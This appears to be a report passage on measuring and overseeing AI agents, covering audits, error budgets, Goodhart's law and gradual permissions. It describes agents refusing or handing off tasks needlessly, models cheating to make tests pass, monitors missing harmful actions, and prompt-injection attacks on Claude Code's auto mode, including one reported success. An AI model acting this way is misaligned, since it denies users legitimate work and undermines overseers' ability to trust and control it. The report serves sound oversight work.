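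The developers chose when to adopt AI, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The comparison also leaves out software that companies write for internal use. But any operator can draw up the same kind of chain of counts for its own agent. At the invented firm, the chain runs from 1,000 proposed changes to 850 merged ones, of which 678 are correct. The final step would be the number of customers whose problem went away.

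### Hours that users say they saved

People can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks allowed AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks that allowed AI took 19% longer. According to IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?*, they still believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster.

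The slowdown result is now out of date, because it was measured with tools from the first half of 2025. METR (2026) began a larger follow-up in August 2025. Developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true gains were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to tell how long a task took. An operator whose staff supervise several agents at once will have the same problem with timesheets.

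Saved time is also different from added value. In a survey from February to April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about both. At the median, respondents said AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of two days. If the display wasn't important enough to build without AI, the researcher hasn't saved two days.

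Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not represent technical workers in general.

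### Customers who stop replying

Customer-service agents often report "resolutions", which sound like outcomes. Intercom, which sells an agent called Fin, counts a resolution when the customer confirms that the answer helped. It also counts an "assumed resolution" when the customer leaves without asking for more help, so a customer who gave up can be recorded the same way as one who found the answer. SparrowDesk, another supplier, assumes a resolution after 24 hours of silence and includes it in the bill.

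The details of these rules matter when comparing suppliers. Fin can also record an outcome, a broader category than a resolution, when it completes a procedure that ends by passing the customer to a person. In the forum thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, by the user bosbeest, Intercom corrected its earlier statement that a conversation wouldn't count as a Fin resolution if a human colleague replied after Fin. Such a conversation can still count if the customer didn't ask for further help. Another forum post, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), says Intercom deducts a resolution if the customer reopens the same conversation, and raises the question of what happens when the customer comes back another way, such as by phone.

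Suppose the invented firm tries a customer-service agent in 1,000 conversations. In 300 the customer confirms that the answer helped, in 500 the customer stops replying, and in 200 the customer asks for a person. The supplier would count the first two groups as resolved and report a resolution rate of 80%. If the confirmations are right, the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

The firm could narrow this range by contacting 50 of the silent customers at random. If 30 said their problem was solved, the estimate for all 500 would be 300, putting the true rate at about 60%, plus or minus 7 percentage points. Customers who gave up may also ignore the follow-up, so the firm should record how many don't answer.

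### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits the more familiar version to Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The paper gives the example of colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

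The psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim in the 1970s. He argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. This claim, known as Campbell's law, also covers damage to the work itself. If staff run pointless tasks to look busy, the firm loses money on those tasks and the count is no longer useful.

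In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the measure further is useless for the real goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. They prove that which law applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by an extreme amount. Token counts look risky on this basis, because an agent stuck in a loop can use a huge number of tokens while achieving nothing, and rewarding the highest counts could reward such loops.

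Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise these mechanisms.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example with an agent metric |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure only partly reflects the goal, so the top scores owe something to other factors | The agent with the best merge rate this month was partly lucky |
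| Extremal | The link between measure and goal breaks down at extreme values | A ten-minute run may mean harder work than a one-minute run, but a ten-hour run may mean a loop |
| Causal | The measure and the goal go together, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal | Productive developers use many tokens, but making others use more tokens doesn't make them productive |
| Adversarial | Someone manipulates the measure for their own ends | Staff give an agent pointless tasks to raise their token counts |

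The causal variant is hard to rule out in He and colleagues' data. Developers who used AI most heavily increased their output the most, but He and colleagues warn that high productivity may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it.

### Who or what distorts the number

Several reports from 2026 describe staff inflating their use of AI, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Amazon employees ran the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard of token use. Amazon had told them that token use wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but several thought their managers were watching it anyway. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, reports that developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce also used extra tokens on purpose to meet usage targets.

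At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 workers and recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, roughly 700 million per worker. Fortune (2026) reports that the leaderboard went down two days after the news broke, and Meta says the employee removed it without being asked. None of these reports establishes what share of the tokens was padding. They show that some staff inflated the count, and that a manager can't tell useful tokens from wasted ones from the total alone.

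Pull request counts may be harder to inflate than token counts, because a reviewer normally has to accept each pull request. That could be one reason He and colleagues found little sign of gaming. This protection disappears if reviewers start approving pull requests without reading them.

Training or selecting an agent on a metric can distort the metric even when staff are honest. If a developer rewards a model whenever tests pass, training strengthens whatever made them pass, which can include cheating. An operator does something similar on a smaller scale when it tries twenty sets of instructions and keeps the one with the highest merge rate. If its reviewers tend to approve changes with confident descriptions, the operator may choose the instructions that produce the most confident descriptions. It should therefore judge the final choice with a measure it didn't use in the selection, such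 as a thorough check of randomly chosen changes.

Managers can also mislead themselves by keeping whichever system scores best. Suppose the invented firm tries ten agents on 100 changes each, and every agent has the same true merge rate of 80%. Chance gives each agent's result a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so the best of the ten will score about 86% on average. When the winner's rate falls back to 80% the next month, the manager may think the agent has got worse.

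If the agents really do differ, the firm can correct for luck. When scores follow a bell curve, the best estimate of an agent's true advantage over the average is

measured advantage × (variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + variance from chance)).

If the true rates also have a standard deviation of 4 points, the fraction is 16/32, or half. The firm should then expect an agent that scored 8 points above average to have a true rate about 4 points above average. For this reason, *Embedded Agency* describes regressional errors as the easiest kind to fix.

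More data reduces the effect of luck but doesn't help if suppliers define a resolution differently. A manager who picks the customer-service agent with the most resolutions will tend to favour suppliers that count a customer's silence as success, even if nobody is cheating. The firm should apply one definition to every candidate before comparing their scores.

### Cheap counts as early warnings

Activity counts are still worth keeping, because they cover everything the agent does and are available long before most evidence about outcomes. A sudden change in a count is a good reason to look at what the agent is doing. For example, the invented firm's agent takes about 330 actions on an average day. If it took 2,000 by noon, someone should check whether it was stuck in a loop, had received an unusually large task, or was doing something it shouldn't.

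Shopify, an e-commerce company, replaced its AI leaderboard with a usage dashboard, flagged unusual jumps in daily spending, and added "circuit breakers" to catch runaway agents, according to *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026). Conaway, who writes for DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, sees some value in usage counts for encouraging hesitant staff and finding people with methods worth sharing. But he considers scores for individuals harmful and suggests measuring tokens by team, application or type of use instead.

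Counts can also reveal side effects of a target. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a count of pull requests without a human review showed that human review was declining, which the target metric didn't show. The researchers recommend setting targets for review coverage and depth as well as output. Those targets could be gamed too, since an approval without a comment still counts as coverage.

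Too many alarms will exhaust the people who respond to them. Suppose the firm watches 20 counts, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any given day. If the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%,

or about five days a month. The firm could start with a few counts whose sudden changes would call for quick action, such as spending, outgoing network traffic and deleted files. It should keep a record of what each alarm turned out to be, and adjust the thresholds that mostly produce false ones.

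An alarm should prompt someone to inspect the work, but it should not trigger an automatic penalty for the team. If staff lose access to an agent whenever their spending jumps, they have a reason to spread the same waste over several days so that the alarm won't detect it.

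## How much checking a decision needs

When someone inspects an agent's work after an alarm, a few cases may be enough to find a loop or runaway spending. Giving the agent more freedom takes more evidence, because the firm needs to estimate how often the agent fails and know how far off that estimate could be.

### Random audits

In a random audit, the invented firm picks changes by lottery, and someone checks each one thoroughly against its ticket. Suppose it audits 100 of its 850 merged changes and finds 20 faulty. The best estimate of the fault rate is 20%, but a different draw might have contained 15 faults, or 26. A 95% confidence interval accounts for this variation between draws. It contains, roughly, every true rate that would make 20 faults in 100 unsurprising. Wilson's method, a standard one, gives an interval of about 13% to 29%, or 113 to 245 of the 850 changes.

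Quadrupling the number of checks only halves the width of the interval. With 400 audited changes and 80 faults, it would run from about 16% to 24%. Whether the extra checks are worthwhile depends on the decision, and showing that an agent is not ready takes far fewer checks than showing that it is. If the firm would let the agent merge its own work only at a fault rate below 5%, 4 faults in 20 checks would be enough to refuse, because the interval for that result starts at about 8%.

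The random sample has to be drawn before anyone looks at the work, or people will pick the changes that are interesting or quick to check. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) sampled from 705 published instruction packages for agents, which their program had flagged for containing instructions to do something many operators forbid. They drew 100 at random, using a published random seed so that others could repeat the draw, and judged 92 of the flags correct (confidence interval 84.8% to 96.5%). But one publisher had supplied 506 of the 705 packages. About 70 of the 100 probably came from that publisher, so the 92% may be a poor guide to the program's accuracy on other publishers' packages.

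### Sampling risky work more heavily

Auditing a simple random sample puts most of the effort into ordinary changes. Suppose 150 of the firm's merged changes touch payments or customer data and 700 do not. A random sample of 100 would include only about 18 of the risky changes. The firm could instead audit 50 from each group.

| Invented audit | Merged | Audited | Faults found | Changes each audited one stands for | Estimated faults |
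|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky changes | 150 | 50 | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Other changes | 700 | 50 | 8 | 14 | 112 |
| All | 850 | 100 | 28 | | 172 |

The raw result, 28 faults in 100, would overstate the fault rate because risky changes are overrepresented. Reweighting corrects this by multiplying each fault by the number of changes it stands for, which gives an estimate of 172 faults in 850 changes, or 20%.

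The firm now knows much more about its risky changes, but the overall estimate is somewhat less precise than a simple random sample would give, because each fault found among the other changes adds 14 to the estimated total. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem in a method that makes a model fail more often on purpose and then reweights the failures. That method's estimate is right on average, but it varies a lot when a few failures have most of the weight. Reweighting also can't account for work that had no chance of selection, so if the firm never audits documentation, the estimate will miss any faults there.

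Auditors can also focus on situations that existing records cover badly. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) runs extra tests in situations that an agent meets often but that its logs rarely contain. In simulations, including a driving task, this improved estimates of the agent's performance, but nobody has shown the same gain for office or coding agents.

### Repeating seeded tests

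Random audits work badly for rare harms. The invented firm's safety check allowed 9,871 actions, of which 11 were harmful, so a reviewer would have to inspect about 900 of them to expect to find one harmful action. Inspecting only the actions that a monitor flags takes less work, but it can't reveal the harmful actions that the monitor missed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends judging flagged cases to estimate false alarms and sampling unflagged ones to estimate misses.

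People at AI companies read very little of what internal agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and that people review about 50 of these after further automatic filtering. Those 50 may contain serious problems, but they can't be used to estimate how often the monitors miss problems, because all of them were flagged.

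Seeded tests add known harmful actions because real work contains too few to measure how well the check catches them. If the firm plants 50 and the check stops 45, the catch rate is 90%, with an interval from about 79% to 96%. The firm should repeat the test with new cases every month, and whenever the check, the agent or the reviewers change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a monitor can look the same to its users as it did last quarter while sending different cases to people. Repeating the test would also show whether reviewers tire, as the test of 1,053 people suggested they do.

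### When the checks find no faults

Suppose the firm checks *n* changes and finds nothing wrong. If each change independently has a chance *ε* of being faulty, the chance that all *n* are sound is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the fault rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *ε*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *ε*, ln(1 − *ε*) is close to −*ε*, so

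*ε* ≈ 3/*n*.

When checks find no faults, the rule of three estimates the 95% upper confidence limit on the fault rate as 3 divided by the number of checks. After 300 clean checks, the fault rate is probably below 1%. The approximation is too rough for 10 checks, where the exact formula gives an upper limit of 25.9% instead of 30%.

Taneja and Weber, whose company develops a permission gate for agents, use this result to criticise the habit of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. They argue that so short a record can't separate a flawless agent from one that gets 25% of its actions wrong. The 25.9% figure is not the chance that the eleventh action fails, which would be about 8% if every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start.

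In their system, an agent may act alone only after an unbroken run of clean approvals, and each rejection resets the count to zero. The last column below shows the average number of approvals this takes for an agent whose failure rate is exactly the highest the operator will accept. The 1% row applies their formulas to a rate they did not list.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean approvals needed in a row | Average approvals before such a run |
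|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | 149 | 965 |
| 1% | 299 | About 1,900 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 |

The same column shows a weakness in the rule. An agent that fails 5% of the time will eventually have 59 clean approvals in a row, and the system will then promote it. The 95% confidence applies to one batch whose size the operator fixed in advance, not to the first clean run in a long series. An operator that wants to check results as they arrive needs methods designed for that, such as those in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), which remain valid when auditors use earlier results to choose the next cases.

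An agent can also pass every check and still have a rare problem. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) calculates that if a problem has a 1% chance of appearing in each run, 96 independent runs have only a 62% chance of finding it. A low failure rate can still add up to many failures. Taneja and Weber point out that at a failure rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions would produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. They advise operators to decide how many failures they can accept in a quarter and use that number to calculate how many checks they need.

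### No successes in 720 attempts

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, to turn the agent against its user. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well Claude Code resists these attacks in auto mode. The testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and tried each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested.

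If the 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate of such attacks. But the ten attempts at each scenario repeat the same attack, and an attack that fails once because the model detects the trick will probably fail the other nine times. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes a standard statistical model in which each test case has its own chance of success, shared by all its runs. In the extreme case where all ten attempts always have the same result, the test contains only 72 independent trials, and the bound is about 4%.

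Reality probably lies between these figures. If *ρ* is the correlation between two attempts at the same scenario, the 720 attempts are worth roughly

720 / (1 + 9*ρ*)

independent ones. A correlation of 0.5 would make them worth about 131, for a bound of 2.3%. The test can't show which correlation is right, because every attempt had the same result.

The test also gives little evidence of how well auto mode stops attacks, because almost none succeeded even without it. With no added safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about two in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. By contrast, the corresponding check in OpenAI's Codex cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83% (42 of 720 attempts). Anthropic notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of its check, which could change the result.

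The 0.4% and 4% figures don't apply to kinds of attack that the testers didn't try. The 72 scenarios were not a random sample of possible attacks, and Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Less than three weeks after Anthropic published the result, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported success against the same mode with a different kind of attack. Willison (2026) took the report seriously because of Rehberger's record. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main version of the attack succeeded in three of five runs, and two other versions in three of five and four of five. Rehberger warned that these samples are too small to give a general success rate, but they do show that the rate for his attack is not close to zero.

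### PagerDuty's fifty groups

An agent that is safe with documentation may be dangerous with payment code, so a firm may want to grant freedom one kind of work at a time. PagerDuty's *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) describes how the company, which makes software for handling technical incidents, plans to do this. Its engineers examined a few thousand pull requests from the previous six months and defined ten categories of work, from documentation and settings at the low-risk end to new features and database restructuring at the high-risk end. Each change also gets one of five impact tiers, based on how far it reaches and how hard it would be to undo, which makes fifty groups in total.

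A language model assigns each change to a group twice. The model first reads the ticket and the agent's plan, so that risky work can get extra oversight before the agent starts. It then reads the finished code and corrects the label if necessary. PagerDuty checks these labels against ones assigned by people. A payment change mislabeled as documentation would not be subject to the stricter rules.

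A group becomes eligible for automatic approval when PagerDuty has seen enough examples and the share that reviewers approved without asking for changes stays above a threshold. The company does not publish the required number of examples or the threshold. People still review any work that no explicit policy covers. As of July 2026, the system was only classifying work and collecting evidence, not yet making merge decisions.

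PagerDuty's engineers acknowledge that approval rates, like merge rates, don't show how carefully anyone reviewed the work. A threshold on approvals therefore needs to be paired with a random audit.

### Losing the evidence once review stops

The engineers' main warning is that once a group starts to merge automatically, reviewers no longer approve or reject its changes. The approval rate that justified the decision is then no longer available to show whether the agent is getting worse.

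PagerDuty proposes to replace the lost evidence in several ways:

- It would track reverts, later fixes, failed releases and incidents.
- It plans to send a sample of automatically merged changes to human reviewers.
- It suggests returning a group to full review from time to time and comparing the results.

The sample is the most valuable of these because reverts and incidents depend on someone noticing a fault, as the invented firm's low revert rate showed. It has to be large enough to be likely to include a faulty change. If 10% of a group's changes are faulty, a monthly sample of 20 has an 88% chance of containing at least one. If 2% are faulty, the chance is only 33%. A return to full review also deals with PagerDuty's concern that early users of an agent tend to be enthusiasts who forgive its mistakes.

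Evidence from before the change in review also has a flaw. Taneja and Weber point out that a record of approved actions measures how often the agent fails with review, but the operator needs to know how often it will fail without it. At the invented firm, 20% of merged changes were faulty, compared with 25% of the changes that reached reviewers (234 of 920). If the firm stopped reviewing because an audit of merged changes looked acceptable, its fault rate would rise by five percentage points. It should audit a random sample of changes before reviewers see them, and keep in the sample any that reviewers later reject.

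*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) builds this requirement into a method for deciding which of an agent's answers may go out without human review. For each candidate rule, experts judge a trial set of the answers it would release. The method then selects the rule that automates the most work while keeping the error rate under a limit. It also controls the chance that the selected rule passed the trial by luck and its true error rate is over the limit.

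### The cost of fifty separate decisions

Suppose the invented firm adopts PagerDuty's fifty groups and wants to show with 95% confidence that each group's fault rate is below 1%. It would need to check 299 changes per group, or 14,950 in total, and find no faults. If the agent proposes 1,000 changes a month, the firm would have to check every one for about 15 months.

Even this assumes that work is spread evenly. A group that receives one change a month would need 299 months, or almost 25 years. A good agent could also fail the test. If 0.1% of its changes are faulty, it has a 74% chance of getting through 299 checks without a fault. The firm could instead decide in advance to allow one fault in 473 checks. This test supports the same 1% bound, and the agent would pass it about 92% of the time.

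If the firm makes fifty decisions, some will probably be wrong. If every group's true fault rate were exactly 1%, each group would have about a 5% chance of passing, so on average two or three of the fifty would pass by luck. To have 95% confidence in all fifty results together, the firm would need 688 faultless checks per group, or 34,400 in total.

Few firms would do this, and for many kinds of work they shouldn't. Suppose the agent makes 500 changes a year to the shop's settings, a fault costs $200 to repair, and a check costs $50. Lowering the acceptable fault rate from 5% to 1% takes 240 more checks, which cost $12,000. Those checks guard against at most 20 faults a year, which would cost $4,000 to repair. If the faults were in payment code and cost $20,000 each, the extra checks would guard against losses of up to $400,000 a year.

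The number of checks should therefore depend on how much damage a fault can do. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats autonomy as drawing on an operator's budgets of money, risk and human attention. It warns against giving agents risky work that is hard to verify, but also against keeping an expensive engineer on repetitive work that an agent can do safely. For irreversible actions, any practical number of checks may be too few. Taneja and Weber's system has 13 kinds of action that an agent can never earn the right to take alone, including deleting repositories and releasing software to live systems, because a clean record doesn't make them reversible.

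### Pooling groups

The firm can reduce the number of checks it needs by combining groups. If it treats all low-impact changes to documentation, settings and outside libraries as one group, it needs 299 checks that find no faults in total. PagerDuty similarly allows one rule to cover several of its groups.

Pooling assumes that the groups have similar fault rates. Suppose a pool contains 280 documentation changes with a true fault rate of 0.2% and 20 payment changes with a rate of 10%. The average is about 0.85%, so the pool meets a 1% limit even though one in ten payment changes is faulty. A random audit that measured this average accurately would still lead to a bad decision about the payment changes.

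A compromise is to let small groups borrow information from the others. Suppose one group has 1 fault in 5 checks, while the rate across all groups is 4%. Taken alone, the group's 20% is almost meaningless. If the firm gives the overall rate as much weight as 45 checks, the group's estimate becomes

(1 + 0.04 × 45) / (5 + 45) = 5.6%.

As the group collects its own results, they gradually outweigh those borrowed from other groups. The same kind of correction allows for luck when a manager picks the best of ten agents. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that borrowing makes estimates steadier but pulls unusual groups towards the average. An operator therefore has to judge the method by its total error, not only by how much the estimates vary.

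That pull is most dangerous for a small, risky group, because it makes the group look safer than it is. The firm can reduce the danger by pooling only within an impact tier and auditing a few changes from every group. In the example, checking 20 of the payment changes would have given the firm an 88% chance of finding at least one fault.

### Error budgets and paired limits

After the firm grants a permission, it needs a rule for how much failure it will accept. Engineers who run large online services use an error budget, which is the amount of failure they allow in a given period. A service that promises to work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it uses up those minutes, the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability.

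*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes applying this kind of budget to the quality of agents' decisions. An agent would get more or less autonomy depending on how much of its budget remained. The budget is only as accurate as the count of failures. If the invented firm allowed 50 faulty merges a month and counted only its 20 reverts, it would appear to be within budget when the true number of faulty merges was 172. The firm should subtract the estimate from its audits, rather than the number of reverts, from the budget.

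A single budget is also easy to stay within, because an agent that refuses every difficult task or passes it to a person will rarely cause harm. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, November 2026) proposes a second budget to prevent this. The first covers prohibited actions, and the second covers only avoidable abstentions, where the agent refused or handed over a task although it had the evidence and authority to finish it.

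| Invented month, 1,000 tasks | Limit | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Needless refusals and hand-offs | 50 | 300 | 40 |
| Within both limits | | No | Yes |

Agent A would look safer under the first limit alone. But its 300 needless hand-offs take up reviewers' time and could tire them, and tired reviewers made less reliable decisions in the simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. To check an agent against the second limit, someone has to examine a random sample of its refusals and hand-offs and decide which were justified.

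Song also wants each test case run three to five times, and counts it as passed only if every run passes. An invented example in the paper shows why an average isn't enough. New instructions for an agent that approves product reviews raise its overall pass rate from 91.0% to 93.5% and cut needless hand-offs from 10 cases to 3. But the agent now publishes personal data in 3 of the 20 cases that test for this, so the new instructions can't be released.

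For safety rules, Song allows no failures in these tests. That is a sensible standard for blocking a release, but passing doesn't show that failures are rare. Passing 20 out of 20 different cases is consistent with a failure rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence, and running each case five times adds little if the runs tend to agree. To rule out a 1% failure rate, an agent would still need to pass about 300 different cases without a failure.

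### When to narrow permissions

Evidence about an agent can quickly go out of date. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore argues that authority should be reversible and continually justified by current evidence, so a long record is not enough. This may be hardest to do for agents that change live systems, where it matters most. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveyed agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. It found fairly strong evidence for agents that only read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change live systems.

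Proposals differ on who should withdraw an agent's permission. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) would demote an agent automatically after a verified incident and make it earn promotion over several review periods. *Soei* (2026), a design for recording the evidence behind coding agents' work, would demote an agent for a particular kind of task when tests or live results cross a threshold. PagerDuty leaves the decision to engineering managers, who may also want to limit an agent's autonomy for other reasons, such as an important launch.

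None of these sources tests its rule against the alternatives. Automatic demotion is faster, which matters when an agent takes thousands of actions a day, but it will sometimes punish bad luck, and staff may hesitate to report an incident that costs them their agent. A firm could combine the two by letting a program narrow permissions at once and requiring a person to restore them. A wrong demotion then costs some extra review, while a slow one could cost much more. The invented firm's rules might look like this:

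| Event | Immediate response | Evidence needed to restore the permission |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | People approve every merge again | A comparison of both models on the same cases, then a random audit of real work |
| The agent takes a forbidden action | Suspend that kind of action for all groups | A repaired cause, and repeated passes on a test based on the incident |
| A safety check's catch rate falls below its limit | People decide on the riskier actions that the check used to allow | A new seeded test with new cases |
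| The agent uses up an error budget | No new permissions, and full review for the groups with the most failures | An audit that shows the fault rate is back under the limit |
| Audits fall behind schedule | Full review for the affected groups | The missing audits |

The last rule is there because a lack of bad news can just mean that nobody has looked.

A model update needs its own rule because it can change an agent's behaviour when the firm has changed nothing. Song treats a replacement that a supplier forces on its customers as a new release, which has to pass the tests again. The firm can save effort by running both models on the same cases and looking only at those where the results differ. Suppose that out of 200 cases, the new model passes 12 that the old one failed and fails 4 that the old one passed. McNemar's test, which Song recommends for such comparisons, gives

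(|12 − 4| − 1)² / (12 + 4) = 3.1.

This is below 3.84, the usual threshold for 95% confidence, so the improvement could be luck. Someone should also read the 4 new failures, because if one is a forbidden action, the overall improvement doesn't matter. Test cases never fully match real work, so Song would then start the new version on a small part of the live work.

After an incident, the firm has to stop work that is under way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that if an agent keeps acting while it waits for a person's decision, the person may refuse an action after the agent has already built on it. Suspending a permission should therefore also cancel queued actions that depend on it. The right repair may not involve the agent's permissions, since the cause could be a badly adjusted monitor or a missing automatic check. Whatever the cause, Song proposes turning the incident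 into a permanent test case that nobody may remove just to make a later version pass.
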